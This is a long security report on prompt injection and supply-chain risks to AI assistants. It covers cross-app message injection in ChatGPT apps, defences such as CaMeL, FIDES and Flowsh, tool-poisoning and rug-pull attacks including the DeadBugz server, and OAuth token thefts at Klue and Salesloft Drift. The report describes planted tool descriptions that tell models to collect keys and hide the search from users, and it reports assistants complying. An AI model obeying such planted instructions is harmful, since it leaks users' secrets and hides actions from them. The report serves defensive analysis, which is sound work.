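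The researchers built two apps, one that finds tourist attractions and one that searches for hotels in a given city. When the user asks the attractions app for viewpoints near Tokyo, it returns a genuine list but also posts a false message into the conversation that the user is actually going to Osaka, with an instruction to look for hotels there. OpenAI lets apps post messages for legitimate purposes, such as asking the model to summarise a result. When the user later asks for hotels, the model calls the hotel app with "Osaka" as the city. The user will probably blame the hotel app for the mistake, even though it worked correctly.

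In another version, the message tells the model to call the hotel app immediately, although the user hasn't asked for a hotel. Both versions worked on all six ChatGPT models that the researchers tested in May 2026, though one model needed different wording. The researchers recorded only whether each attack worked on each model, not how often. Since they never published their apps, the experiment doesn't show whether OpenAI's review would have rejected the malicious one.

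The researchers found two undocumented settings that made the attack stronger. With them, an app could hide its message from the user and give it the same priority as the platform's own instructions. None of the third-party apps whose code they could analyse used these settings.

Whether GPT 5.5 Thinking followed the instructions depended on how they arrived. It followed none of the versions that the researchers placed in the structured data an app returns, which is close to how Context7 delivered its rules, but it did follow the same kind of order in a posted message. Wang, Jha and Lin blame the shared context, which has no reliable record of which app wrote what. They reported their findings to OpenAI on 9 March 2026. OpenAI ruled the report out of scope for its bug bounty, which treats prompt injection as a matter of model behaviour. The undocumented settings still worked in May.

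If a bank reviews its connectors one at a time, it may approve both the news node and the market database, but it won't find out whether an article from the news node could change which company the model looks up in the database.

### Filtering text and training models

Upstash's fix sanitises the rules before serving them. A filter of this kind can remove phrases that are obviously out of place, but documentation consists largely of instructions, and a harmful instruction can look exactly like a legitimate one. Catching a harmful "Run this command to install the package" would require checking whether the package is safe.

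Suppliers of filters often advertise that they catch 95% of attacks, which Willison calls a failing grade in security. An attacker can keep trying. Suppose an attacker registers 20 libraries, each with differently worded rules, and each has an independent 5% chance of getting past the filter. The chance that at least one gets through is

1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64%

AI developers have also trained models to ignore planted instructions, and the best results are now far above 95%. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a test of its coding assistant. Auto mode scans fetched content for signs of an injection and adds a warning if it finds any. A separate classifier checks each action against the user's request and blocks dangerous ones. Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to try 72 hidden-instruction scenarios ten times each, using web pages and tool results. An attack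 counted as successful if it would have caused irreversible harm, such as data theft or fraud.

| Model and product | Attack success with action checks | Attack success without them |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 in Claude Code | 0% | 0.09% on average |
| GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's Codex | 5.83% | 19.03% |

None of the 720 attempts succeeded against any of the three Claude models in auto mode. Without auto mode, the average success rate was 0.09%, or two successes in 2,160 attempts if the average covers 720 attempts on each model. Most of the resistance therefore came from the models themselves, and the test can't show how much auto mode adds.

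The 720 failed attempts are also less conclusive than they might seem, because they covered only 72 scenarios and the ten attempts at each were much alike. If an attacker could succeed in 4% of all such scenarios, a random sample of 72 would still have about a 5% chance of including none of them. Trajectory Labs had optimised the attacks against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7, whereas real attackers can keep adjusting their wording to the current model, much as Bin Munir and colleagues reworded false documents to get past their own filters.

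Anthropic's other tests suggest that the classifier alone misses a fair number of dangerous actions. In a study with 1,053 paid testers, it blocked 89% of the dangerous commands the researchers had slipped in. The testers, who saw the same commands as ordinary requests for approval, stopped only 13.6%. After Anthropic improved the classifier, its miss rate on artificial attacks designed by the safety company Apollo Research fell from 12% to 7%. Anthropic says auto mode doesn't eliminate the risk and still recommends that people review high-stakes changes themselves.

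The day after Anthropic published these results, Willison wrote that he would love to believe them but wanted more independent confirmation. He agreed that auto mode was better than constantly asking people for approval, but described an attack that he couldn't see any version of it stopping. In it, a software package's instructions tell the assistant to download model files with a certain tool before running the tests. This is a normal requirement, but the tool steals the user's data. Later that month, Willison (2026) reported in *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode* that the security researcher Johann Rehberger had got past auto mode with a method that didn't depend on the model obeying planted instructions.

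### Separating planning from reading

Even with filters and training, the same model still reads untrusted text and decides what to do next. In 2023, Willison proposed the Dual LLM pattern, which splits this work between two models. A quarantined model with no tools reads the untrusted text, so the planning model, which has the tools, doesn't see it.

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind presented in 2025, follows this pattern. The planning model turns the user's request into a short program, written in a restricted form of Python, before it reads any fetched data. Other software runs the program, tracks where each piece of data came from, and checks every tool call against a policy. Fetched text can fill in a value in the program but can't add a step to it. If a user asked for documentation, the program would fetch and use it, and the planted rules couldn't add a line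 that uploads passwords.

*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) reports that CaMeL was much more secure than several filtering and prompting defences on AgentDojo, a standard set of test tasks, with a fairly modest loss of usefulness. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) criticises CaMeL's use of Python, because some of Python's features make it hard to prove where information can flow, and recommends a simpler language made for the purpose.

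A fixed plan doesn't suit every task. A coding assistant, for example, often has to see an error message before it can choose its next step. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) presents FIDES, a Microsoft system that lets the planning model choose one step at a time. FIDES controls the risk with labels, using information-flow control, a method from older computer security.

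Each piece of data has a label with two parts. The integrity part is T for trusted or U for untrusted, and the confidentiality part is the set of people who may read the data. When the system combines two pieces of data, the result is trusted only if both pieces were, and only people who could read both may read it:

(*i*₁, *R*₁) ⊔ (*i*₂, *R*₂) = (*i*, *R*₁ ∩ *R*₂), where *i* is T if *i*₁ and *i*₂ are both T, and U otherwise

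The symbol ⊔ means "combined with", and ∩ keeps only the readers that both sets share. Suppose only the credit team may read a trusted loan memo, and anyone may read an untrusted news article. A summary of the two is untrusted, and only the credit team may read it.

Before each tool call, ordinary software checks the labels against a policy. The two basic rules are:

- A consequential action, such as a payment, may go ahead only if untrusted data had no influence on the decision to take it.
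- Data may go out only if everyone who would receive it is in its set of permitted readers.

The owner can require both rules for an action or only one. The check doesn't use a language model, so persuasive wording has no effect on it.

With labels alone, one untrusted article would make the whole conversation untrusted and block most later actions. FIDES avoids this by storing untrusted results in variables. The planning model sees only a variable's name and can pass the variable to a tool without reading the contents. If the contents must be read, the planning model gives the variable to a quarantined model, whose answer goes into a new variable with the same restrictions.

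### The Context7 attack in a labelled system

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on office, travel, banking and messaging tasks. The same rules would apply to the Context7 attack in a coding assistant. Suppose a programmer asks for a calendar on a web page and names the library to use.

1. The programmer's request enters the conversation as trusted. The planning model requests the library's documentation from Context7, and the check allows this because no untrusted text has influenced the request.
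2. Context7 returns the documentation and the planted rules. The system labels everything untrusted, because strangers can write to Context7. It stores the reply in a variable and shows the planning model only the variable's name.
3. The planning model asks the quarantined model to write the calendar code using the documentation. The quarantined model reads the planted rules and may try to obey them, but it has no tools for opening the .env file, uploading it or deleting anything. It can only return text, which the system labels untrusted.
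4. The planning model saves the new code in the project folder. The contents are untrusted but the decision to save them isn't, and the policy can allow that combination.
5. If the code fails, the planning model may open the variable and read the documentation itself. The planted orders now reach a model that has tools, and the whole conversation becomes untrusted. Suppose the model obeys and opens the .env file. Reading a file may be allowed, but the conversation now contains data that only the programmer may read.
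6. The model tries to upload the passwords. The system blocks the upload because the attacker isn't a permitted reader. The model then tries to delete files, and the system blocks this too if the policy treats deletion as a consequential action.

The theft fails even though the attacker has completely fooled the model by the last step. This result depends on the system being able to determine what each action will do, which is difficult for a coding assistant because it often works through a shell, a program that runs typed commands. One short command can start a script that reads hundreds of files and contacts several websites.

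*Flowsh* (Kim, Trampert and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with a shell that observes commands while they run. The shell records which files a command opens and which sites it contacts, and combines their labels. It checks network requests before sending them because they can't be undone. It holds file changes in a temporary layer and applies them only if the policy allows it or the user approves. It also stores labels with the files, so the code saved in step 4 would still be untrusted if the assistant ran it a week later.

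Flowsh would block the upload, but it might allow the deletion. In the tests, its policy let commands influenced by untrusted content change files in the task's own folder, because an assistant that has read outside documentation couldn't otherwise save its work. A planted instruction to delete the project's files would therefore succeed unless the owner had listed them as protected.

Everything after step 2 also depends on somebody having labelled Context7 untrusted. Many programmers would have labelled it trusted because they relied on it every day. Flowsh gives a whole website one label, so it can't distinguish a well-known library's documentation from a stranger's. The same limit applies to GitHub, which hosts both a company's own code and everyone else's. Kim and colleagues labelled package repositories as trusted in their tests. With that setting, Willison's malicious package would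 arrive as trusted data, and its instructions could lead to an upload that the policy allows.

### Security and lost usefulness

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, which has 97 user tasks and 36 attacker goals in four simulated settings. With GPT-4o, an unprotected system carried out the attacker's goal 152 times. FIDES without policy checks did so 21 times, mostly because the planning model opened variables and read the attacker's text. No attack succeeded when the policy checks were on.

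The next table gives the percentage of user tasks that each system completed when there was no attack.

| System | Office | Travel | Banking | Slack messaging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 75.0 | 70.0 | 98.8 | 93.3 |
| Labels and checks, no variables | 37.0 | 73.0 | 37.5 | 20.0 |
| FIDES with checks | 59.0 | 41.0 | 52.5 | 47.6 |

The average over the four settings falls from 84% without protection to 50% with FIDES. Some of the loss comes from GPT-4o's mistakes with variables, and OpenAI's stronger o1 model raised the travel figure from 41% to 68%. Other losses are unavoidable because several banking tasks ask the assistant to read a file and follow its instructions, such as making a payment, which the policy is meant to prevent.

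Labelling was also easier than it would be in practice. AgentDojo has no labels, so Costa and colleagues marked a type of data as untrusted if at least one of the benchmark's attacks used it. The labels therefore covered every attack in the test, whereas an operator labelling real data has to guess where attacks will come from.

The Flowsh tests used a much newer model, GPT-6.2 Sol, and made a harsher assumption. A simulated attacker dictated everything the model did as soon as planted text reached it, so the tests measured the defence alone, without help from the model's training. All 51 attacks succeeded without protection, and none of 40 succeeded with Flowsh.

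Kim and colleagues also ran 17 ordinary tasks, such as managing email and comparing a confidential project with published work, three times each. Without protection, the assistant completed 94% of the runs. With Flowsh, it completed 88% if somebody was available to approve blocked actions and 59% if nobody was. The size of the drop depended heavily on the data involved.

| Data the task required | Runs completed with approvals | Runs completed without approvals |
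|---|---|---|
| Trusted data only | 18 of 18 | 18 of 18 |
| Untrusted data, nothing private | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 |
| Untrusted and private data | 21 of 27 | 6 of 27 |

The analyst's question belongs in the last row because it needs both the bank's loan files and outside news. A bank connects a platform to outside sources largely to answer questions like this one, so it can't treat the lost tasks as rare.

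Approvals recover most of the lost tasks, but the tests simulated an approver who never made a mistake. Anthropic's testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Flowsh might get better decisions from people because it interrupts them less. It made 1.2 requests per completed task, compared with 6.7 for a system that requested approval for every action it couldn't guarantee to be safe. Flowsh can also tell the user which protected file or destination is involved, but Kim and colleagues haven't yet tested whether this helps people decide.

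### What labels leave unprotected

A false fact can still pass through a labelled system as data. In step 3, the quarantined model could read documentation that recommends an insecure way to store passwords and write code that stores them that way. The system would label the code untrusted and save it. Costa and colleagues describe an email that gets the quarantined model to produce an empty summary, which the planning model then sends to a colleague. A stricter policy could forbid sending any text based on untrusted data, but then the assistant couldn't summarise emails from outside.

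FIDES can limit the quarantined model to a yes-or-no answer, which leaves no room for hidden instructions. This helps when the task is only to check whether an email contains a meeting request. But if the analyst asks whether the freight company is insolvent, a forged article can still change the answer from no to yes.

The labels also don't cover what an outsider can infer from the platform's behaviour. If the platform searches the news node for strikes only when a loan file mentions missed deliveries, an outsider who knows this and sees the search can tell that a file mentions them, even if the search contains no words from the file.

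Finally, FIDES and Flowsh rely on tool descriptions being trustworthy. The planning model has to read the descriptions to use the tools, so the system can't hide them in variables. If an operator changes a description after the bank has approved the connector, any instructions in it reach the planning model as trusted text, and the checks treat the resulting actions as if the analyst had requested them.

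## Connectors that change after approval: a six-week count and the DeadBugz campaign

When a company approves a connector, it approves the tools and descriptions the connector has that day, but these can change later. PromptArmor's *Claude and ChatGPT Connectors Change Every 9 Minutes* reports that, of 2,517 connectors already live on Claude and ChatGPT, 931 (37%) changed between mid-May and the end of June 2026. Their operators added 1,686 tools, rewrote 1,127 tool descriptions and changed the inputs that 664 tools accept. Twenty-one connectors that could previously only read data gained tools that create, edit or delete it.

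Dropbox's connector changed in several ways.

| Dropbox connector | Start of study | End of study |
|---|---|---|
| Tools | 8 | 24 |
| Tools that can write | 3 | 10 |
| Tools marked destructive | 0 | 4 |
| Permission scopes | 0 | 8 |
| Adds its own instructions to the model's input | No | Yes |

A destructive tool can delete or overwrite something. A permission scope is a right that an access token can carry. A company that approved this connector in mid-May approved no tools marked as destructive, but six weeks later the connector had four.

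The last row refers to a field that ChatGPT introduced around the time the count began. The field lets an operator put instructions into the model's input separately from the tool descriptions, and 283 connectors used it by the end of June. One of them, Aleph, uses it to instruct the model to call a feedback tool whenever a result is wrong or incomplete. PromptArmor points out that the feedback could contain whatever sensitive data the user was working on.

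PromptArmor sells connector monitoring, so it gains from alarming numbers. Its figure of one change "every 9 minutes" covers all the connectors combined, and averages fewer than three changes per connector over six weeks. The firm identifies none of the changes as an attack, and most look like ordinary product updates, such as a storage company letting users do more with their files. They still matter to anyone who relies on an earlier review. For example, LSEG, which sells the kind of market data the analyst uses, added 14 tools to its connector on 27 May.

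### Why a public registry looks more stable

*Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly* (Bharti, 2026) found much less change in the official MCP registry across 120 snapshots taken over 89 days, from 30 April to 28 July. Three-quarters of the entries never changed, and the 5% that changed most accounted for 61% of all changes.

About 1.5% of entries changed on a typical day. If every change fell on a different entry, the share that had changed after 30 days would be

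1 − (1 − 0.01465)³⁰ ≈ 36%

Bharti measured 11.9%, because the same busy entries keep changing. The registry's short descriptions changed even less often, at 3.3% in 30 days.

But the model reads a server's tool descriptions, which the registry entry doesn't include. The entry's own description has at most 100 characters. In *Same Name, Different Server*, Kraishan (2026) found no tool definitions in 72,606 version records from the registry. An operator can therefore rewrite every tool without changing the entry, and the server would still count among Bharti's stable three-quarters. Studies that look at the tools themselves find more change. According to *MCPEvol-Bench* (2026), operators had modified 32.5% of their servers' original tools by the latest version and deprecated another 22.1%.

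PromptArmor suggests judging how likely a vendor is to change its connector by how often it has done so before. Bharti tested a similar policy on the registry, re-auditing the 5% of entries that had changed most. It caught only about 20% of the already listed entries whose descriptions later changed. An entry whose description had changed in the first half of the study was 4.8 times as likely as others to change in the second, but few entries had such a history. About half of the later description changes came from entries too new to rank.

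Bharti recommends rechecking an entry as soon as its text changes, and rechecking the whole registry at fixed intervals. Near the end of the study, rechecking changed entries would have required about 39 checks a day. A weekly pass through all 19,000 entries would add about 2,700 a day.

### Tool poisoning and rug pulls

Tool poisoning is indirect prompt injection through a tool description. The security company Invariant Labs named it in April 2025, and its *MCP Security Notification* (2025) demonstrates it with a tool that adds two numbers. The tool's description contained instructions for the model to read the user's private login key and a file of connector settings, pass their contents to the tool in an extra input called "sidenote", and distract the user with an explanation of arithmetic.

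The coding assistant Cursor complied. It asked the user to confirm the call, but its dialogue box didn't show the full input, so the user couldn't see the key.

A poisoned description can do harm even if the model never calls the tool it describes. In a second test, the description of a tool for adding numbers contained an instruction to send all email to the attacker's address. Cursor then used a separate, trustworthy email tool to send email to that address, even when the user had named a different recipient.

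In a rug pull, an operator offers a harmless tool, waits for approval and then changes it. Invariant Labs warned that the operator could add poisoned instructions after a careful user had read the original description.

Such attacks seem to be rare. Kraishan scanned the source code of 14,353 registry servers for openly malicious instructions in tool descriptions and found none, although the scan could not detect disguised ones. A platform that raises an alert for every changed description will therefore mostly flag harmless updates.

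### What the specification asks of clients

*ETDI* (2025), a proposal for stronger tool definitions, explains why clients miss rug pulls. Once a user has approved a tool, the client typically doesn't fetch its full definition again before each use and compare it with the approved one. If the operator changes the definition but keeps the tool's name and version number, nothing prompts the client to ask for approval again.

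The July 2026 revision of MCP leaves this gap open. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), which sets the current rules for tools, allows an operator to change the tool list over time and recommends notifying clients that have asked for such notices. A hostile operator would ignore that recommendation. The document doesn't require or recommend that clients keep the old definition, compare it with the new one or ask the user to approve the tool again.

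The SEP-1766 proposal would make operators publish a digest of every tool, which is a short code that changes whenever the tool's definition does. It was still open on 1 May, according to MCP Hangar's *ADR-004* (2026), and Model Context Protocol's list of July changes (2026) doesn't include it.

That list does include a rule relevant to rug pulls. A server must now give the same tool list on every connection, and *Tools* adds that earlier requests must not alter it. The tool list may still vary with the user's permissions. Older servers don't follow this rule, and Wang and colleagues note that the specification sets no date for retiring the earlier versions.

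Labels such as "read-only" and "destructive" offer little protection against a dishonest operator, because the operator supplies them. According to a March post on the Model Context Protocol blog (2026), the labels are only hints, and clients must treat them as untrusted by default.

### DeadBugz

In August 2026, researchers at Pillar Security found someone trying to spread a server whose descriptions turned malicious during use. *Deadbugz* (Fogel, 2026), the company's original disclosure, describes an MCP server called "productivity-suite" with two tools, one for formatting text and one for summarising it.

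The server counts each client's tool calls. Until the third call, its descriptions are harmless. After that, its tool list and ready-made prompts contain instructions to look for login keys, cloud passwords and the user's command history, and to hide the search from the user. The tools keep their names and still work normally.

The server's code contained the malicious text from the start, so the operator didn't have to change anything after approval. The effect on the client is the same as in a rug pull, because a harmful description replaces the harmless one that someone approved.

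On 10 August, one GitHub account tried to spread the server by submitting 23 pull requests, which are proposed changes to other people's projects, within 74 minutes. Seventeen would have added the server's address to a project's connector settings, and four would have made the project run a hidden script on the programmer's computer. The other two were submissions to directories. When Pillar reviewed the requests, 19 were closed, four were open and no project had merged any through GitHub's usual process. Fogel names no victims, so the attack may never have reached anyone.

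A quick review misses the change because someone who reads the tool list and tries each of the two tools once makes only two calls. An outside monitoring service can miss it too, because the server counts the service's calls separately from the bank's and might still send the service the harmless list when the bank's platform already receives the malicious one. A reviewer could have found the instructions in the server's public source code, but the operator of a remote server doesn't have to publish its code, or to run the code it publishes.

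### How the safeguards compare

The table compares five safeguards against two changes. The server either sends a new description, as in DeadBugz, or keeps the same description but returns different data.

| Safeguard | New description | Same description, different data |
|---|---|---|
| Comparing a hash of the definitions at every fetch | Catches it | Misses it |
| Pinning the version | Works only for software the platform runs itself | Works only for software the platform runs itself |
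| Signed definitions | Miss it if the operator signs the new text | Miss it |
| Periodic re-review | Catches it if the reviewer makes enough calls | Catches it if the reviewer tests the affected data |
| Comparing responses with recorded ones | Misses it if the responses stay the same | Catches it if a test query reaches the change |

A hash is a short code computed from a text. With a standard method such as SHA-256, changing even one letter gives a different code, and nobody knows a practical way to write a second text with the same code. The client first puts the tool's name, description and input specification into a fixed order, so that a harmless rearrangement doesn't count as a change. It then computes

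*h* = SHA-256(definition)

and stores *h* when somebody approves the tool. Whenever it fetches the tool list, it computes the hash again. If the result differs from *h*, the client withholds the tool from the model and asks for a new approval.

This comparison would catch DeadBugz the first time the client fetched the list after the third call. It has to happen in the client that does the real work, since another client may receive a different list. It must also cover all the text the model reads, including ChatGPT's new field for connector instructions. DeadBugz changed its ready-made prompts as well as its tool descriptions, so a hash of the tools alone would miss the instructions in the prompts. In *hardened-mcp-server*, a personal learning project, the programmer jkelly-dev1 found that hashing only what the approval dialogue had shown caught one case in eight.

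The server's address needs checking too. Kraishan found 370 registry servers that had moved to a different host while keeping their names. Most were probably routine moves, but neither the registry nor a client can distinguish a move from a takeover, so Kraishan recommends asking users for consent again when the host changes.

Some software already makes such comparisons. Microsoft's *MCP Security Gateway* specifies a program that sits between the model's software and its MCP servers and raises an alert when a tool differs from a stored version. Code published by Socket shows that the "ai" package, a common toolkit for building AI applications, can hash tool descriptions to detect rug pulls.

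Another option is to show the model only a fixed copy of the tool definitions. The software company Vercel offers a program that makes one. A model that read only the copy wouldn't see DeadBugz's altered tool list. However, the tools still call the live server, and they may fail if the operator changes the inputs they need.

### Who reviews the alerts

A hash shows that a definition has changed, but somebody still has to judge the change. At the average rate in PromptArmor's count, a bank with 20 connectors would see about 28 new tools, rewritten descriptions and altered inputs in six weeks. One administrator could read them all with some care. If the platform instead asked every analyst to approve each change, most would probably learn to click "yes", as Anthropic's testers often did with dangerous commands.

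Administrators can already control some of these changes. PromptArmor's *The Risks of Connectors in Your AI Applications* describes a ChatGPT setting that blocks all functions added to a connector later, or allows only those that read data. Either option would have kept Dropbox's new write tools out of use until an administrator reviewed them. But the setting applies only to new functions, and an operator can also poison the description of an existing one.

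A digital signature on a definition lets the client check that the text came from the holder of a particular key and hasn't been altered since. This protects against someone who breaks into a server without getting the key, but not against the operator, who can sign a harmless description in May and a malicious one in June. ETDI therefore combines signatures with version numbers and fresh approval. Sharif covers signing, pinning and detecting rug pulls in a draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which sets internet standards.

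Pinning a version means not updating to a new one automatically. In 2025, an update to a counterfeit package called postmark-mcp began secretly copying users' outgoing email, which anyone who had pinned the earlier version would have avoided. On a remote server, though, the operator can change the code and report the same version number.

### When the description stays the same

Even a pinned package can begin to return different results. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ProbeID*, sent the same queries to 59 tools from 16 published servers over eleven weeks without changing the versions. Seven tools changed their responses:

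- Three weather tools had new content, as they should.
- A tool that recommends Amazon documentation gave increasingly different answers, although its recorded version stayed the same.
- Three tools changed the form of their error messages after the researchers reinstalled them, because the packages allowed a newer version of another piece of software that they used.

Chen and colleagues found no sign of malice in any of these changes. A hostile operator could make similar changes without altering the definition, so its hash would stay the same.

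ProbeID compares responses instead. When a company approves a tool, ProbeID sends the tool up to 512 test queries and stores the answers, leaving out details that always vary, such as timestamps. Later, ProbeID repeats a random selection of the queries and refuses the tool if the new answers differ too much from the stored ones. The selection has to stay secret, or a hostile operator could answer only those queries correctly.

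The researchers tested the check on an AI agent performing 16 tasks, after replacing some of its tools with versions that had the same descriptions but returned altered data. The check reduced the number of tasks in which the agent received wrong values from 15 to nine. All the remaining wrong values came from two tools whose test queries never reached the alteration. The agent's success score was perfect either way, so someone who looked only at completed tasks would not have noticed the wrong data.

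The chance of catching a change depends on how much of the data it affects. Suppose a tool always gives the same answer to the same query, and an attacker leaves a share *s* of the answers unaltered. If the software compares answers exactly, the chance that *m* random queries find at least one altered answer is

1 − *s*ᵐ

If the attacker alters one answer in 20, *s* is 0.95 and 60 queries find the change 95% of the time. But an operator who wanted to mislead the bank might alter only the freight company's record. If the market database covers 10,000 companies, *s* is 0.9999, and even 512 random queries would find the change only 5% of the time. Always including the freight company in the test would help, but the bank would have to know in advance which record to watch.

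The analyst's sources also change for good reasons. Share prices move all day, and a news node should return current articles. Stored answers are useful for checking tools that convert units or look up fixed records, but they can't show whether a new price or article is genuine. The bank could check new prices and articles against another vendor's.

The specification recommends that clients validate results before giving them to the model, and Microsoft's gateway inspects every response. These checks can find a missing field, a word where a number should be, or a sentence that looks like an instruction, but they would miss a false credit rating in the right format.

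Some harmful behaviour never shows in a connector's responses. A connector that sends an email correctly and also copies it to a stranger returns the same confirmation as before, so neither hashing its definition nor comparing its responses would reveal the copy. The platform can watch for unexpected network traffic if it runs the connector, but if the operator runs it, the copying happens on machines the platform can't see.

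## Stolen access tokens: the Klue breach of 2026

In June 2026, attackers copied the access tokens that Klue, a market-intelligence platform, used to read its customers' sales databases. They then used the tokens to download the data directly. A database will usually return data to anyone who presents a valid token, so the attackers planted no documents and altered no tool descriptions.

### How a platform gets a token

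Zhou and colleagues describe the OAuth exchange that remote MCP servers use to issue tokens. If the bank's platform were connecting to the market database for the first time, the exchange would go like this:

1. The platform's client contacts the vendor's MCP server without a token. The server refuses the request and replies with the address of an authorization server, which logs users in and issues tokens.
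2. The client registers with the authorization server and receives a client ID. It also gives a callback address, where it wants to receive the result of the login.
3. The client generates a random string, called the verifier, and keeps it secret. It then opens the vendor's login page in the analyst's browser. The link contains the client ID, the callback address, the permissions the client wants and a hash of the verifier.
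4. The analyst logs in on the vendor's page and agrees to the permissions. The platform never receives the password.
5. The authorization server sends the browser to the callback address with a one-time code.
6. The client sends the code and the verifier to the authorization server, which hashes the verifier and compares the result with the hash from step 3. If they match, it issues an access token. Someone who intercepted only the code couldn't exchange it.

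The authorization server often issues a refresh token as well. An access token may expire after an hour, but the client can use the refresh token to get a new one without involving the analyst. The platform can therefore prepare a report overnight, and the connection can stay open for months.

A token's scope might allow a client to read share prices but not to change a portfolio. Many services offer only coarse scopes, such as access to everything the consenting user can see. Scopes can also widen later, as they did in Dropbox's connector.

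Changing the password doesn't necessarily cancel a token, because the database checks the token, not the password, and the client renews the token without a new login. Some services cancel existing tokens after a password change, but OAuth doesn't require this.

It is also hard for the database to detect a stolen token. The database checks that the token is genuine, hasn't expired and covers the requested data. Most access tokens are bearer tokens, which aren't tied to a particular holder, so a thief's query passes the same checks as the platform's. There is also no unusual login beforehand to detect. Microsoft's *Defending SaaS-based applications against ShinyHunters OAuth abuse* (2026), which covers the Klue breach and similar campaigns, reports that the thieves' activity often looked the same as normal use of an approved integration.

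### How the attackers got into Klue

Salesforce Ben's *Another OAuth Hack* describes Klue as an AI platform for competitive intelligence. Klue produces "battlecards", short briefings that help salespeople compete with rival products. Customers connected Klue to Salesforce, which stores their client and deal records, and to other services such as Gong, which records sales calls. Klue held the tokens for these connections.

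According to Klue's *CrowdStrike Investigation Summary* (2026), the attackers broke in on 11 June with a GitHub personal access token, which lets a program act in GitHub on the token owner's behalf. They used it to add code to Klue's integration service that collected customers' OAuth access and refresh tokens. They then used the OAuth tokens to access the customers' Salesforce databases. CrowdStrike, the security company that investigated for Klue, couldn't determine how the attackers had obtained the GitHub token.

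Earlier reports had blamed an old credential. The security company Huntress (2026), a Klue customer and one of the victims, wrote that Klue had created the credential for a prototype integration and left it active after abandoning the prototype. BetaKit traced it to a limited pilot in 2022. The credential may be the same GitHub token, but CrowdStrike's published findings don't mention the pilot.

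Datadog's *Detecting the Klue supply chain attack in Salesforce instances* (2026) dates the first suspicious activity to 12:56 UTC on 11 June. Automated scripts requested records of contacts, accounts, deals, contracts and support cases. The extraction lasted about 24 hours, with bursts of nearly a thousand queries in 15 minutes, according to SecuriTricks' *Klue Integration Abused in Salesforce Data Theft* (2026), which summarises findings by the security firm ReliaQuest.

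Klue learned of the breach on 12 June. It says Salesforce alerted it, but *Klue Breach Enables Hackers to Compromise Cybersecurity Firms* (Poireault, 2026) credits ReliaQuest with the first warning. Klue disabled the GitHub token and replaced its OAuth credentials that morning. On 13 June, it sent customers a general alert that didn't identify the victims. On 16 June, Huntress employees began receiving emails that gave them 48 hours to reply. A group calling itself Icarus claimed the attack, and on 22 June it published data from Huntress and several other companies.

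### What the attackers took

The security firms Huntress, ReliaQuest, Recorded Future, Jamf and Tanium confirmed that the attackers had reached their Salesforce data. FINRA, which oversees US brokerage firms, counted more than a dozen affected organisations in its *Cybersecurity Alert* (2026), including LastPass, BeyondTrust, HackerOne and Snyk. The full number may be much higher. A second group that claimed to have the stolen data named nearly 200 companies, but Huntress had not verified the claim.

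The attackers took business contacts, price quotes, subscription details and salespeople's notes from Huntress's Salesforce records. In Gong, they reached only information about Huntress employees. Huntress found no sign that they had taken passwords or payment card data, or reached its security products. *Klue Confirms Breach Exposed CRM Data Across Integrations* (Millward, 2026) reports that the head of one company that uses Huntress said the data seemed relatively low-level. The data could still help a criminal write a convincing email about a customer's next renewal.

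The attackers used the integration to query Salesforce directly, without going through a model. The theft would have worked the same way if Klue's product had contained no AI. Safeguards that protect models, such as filters for hidden instructions, FIDES's labels and hashes of tool descriptions, would not have stopped it.

### Salesloft Drift, ten months earlier

In an earlier and apparently larger breach, the stolen tokens belonged to Drift, an AI chat agent that Salesloft sold for talking to potential customers. CyberScoop's *Hundreds of Salesforce customers impacted by attack spree* quotes a Google analyst who knew of more than 700 potentially affected organisations. Salesforce referred to a "small number of customers".

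| | Salesloft Drift, 2025 | Klue, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Way in | Salesloft's GitHub account, then Drift's Amazon cloud systems | A GitHub token, then code added to Klue's integration service |
| Data theft | At least 8 to 18 August | 11 to 12 June |
| Organisations affected | More than 700, potentially | More than a dozen confirmed, nearly 200 on an unverified list |
| Apparent aim | Finding passwords and keys | Extortion |

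Infosecurity Magazine's *Salesloft* reports that the Drift attackers had been in Salesloft's GitHub account at some point between March and June 2025, so they may have had months to prepare. According to CyberScoop, Salesloft didn't explain at the time how the attackers got into the account or why the OAuth tokens were in the cloud systems they reached.

Larsen, Lin and colleagues found in *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (2025) that the Drift attackers searched the data they had downloaded for passwords and for keys to Amazon and Snowflake cloud accounts. A support record can contain a password that a customer sent while asking for help, so a thief with a token that only reads such records can still get into other systems.

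Investigators first thought the theft affected only Salesforce connections. On 28 August, Google confirmed that the attackers had also used Drift's email tokens to open a very small number of Google Workspace accounts. It told customers to treat every token connected to Drift as potentially compromised.

Neither breach exploited a flaw in Salesforce itself, and the published accounts of Drift and Klue describe no manipulation of a model. Attackers have also obtained tokens by phone. Microsoft describes callers who pretended to be IT support and talked employees into approving a malicious app disguised as a Salesforce tool. The employee completes a genuine OAuth exchange, and the attacker receives a new token.

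### Two measurements of remote MCP servers

In a May 2026 study, Zhou and colleagues looked for weaknesses in how MCP servers issue tokens. Of the 7,973 live servers they found, 2,428 used OAuth and 2,312 used fixed tokens or keys. They could test the full OAuth exchange on 119 servers, using a coding assistant as the client. They recorded the traffic, sent altered requests and checked every suspected flaw by hand.

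All 119 servers had at least one flaw, and the total was 325. The most common were these:

| Flaw | Servers affected |
|---|---|
| Anyone can register a client with any callback address | 114 |
| The client can omit the verifier or use a weakened form of the check | 81 |
| The consent page doesn't show the callback address | 72 |
| The server doesn't strictly check the callback address in a login request | 28 |

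An attacker can exploit the first flaw by registering a client with a callback address that the attacker controls. The attacker then sends the analyst a link to the vendor's real login page. If the analyst logs in and consents, the authorization server sends the one-time code to the attacker, who exchanges it for a token. The verifier doesn't prevent this, because the attacker started the exchange and chose the verifier. A consent page that shows the callback address gives the analyst a chance to notice the attack.

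This attack requires a separate victim for each token, whereas one intrusion at Klue yielded the tokens of many customers. The result for the 119 servers can't be generalized to all OAuth servers, because Zhou and colleagues tested only servers that let clients register automatically and excluded 316 with strict corporate access controls. They confirmed the 325 flaws without taking over real users' accounts.

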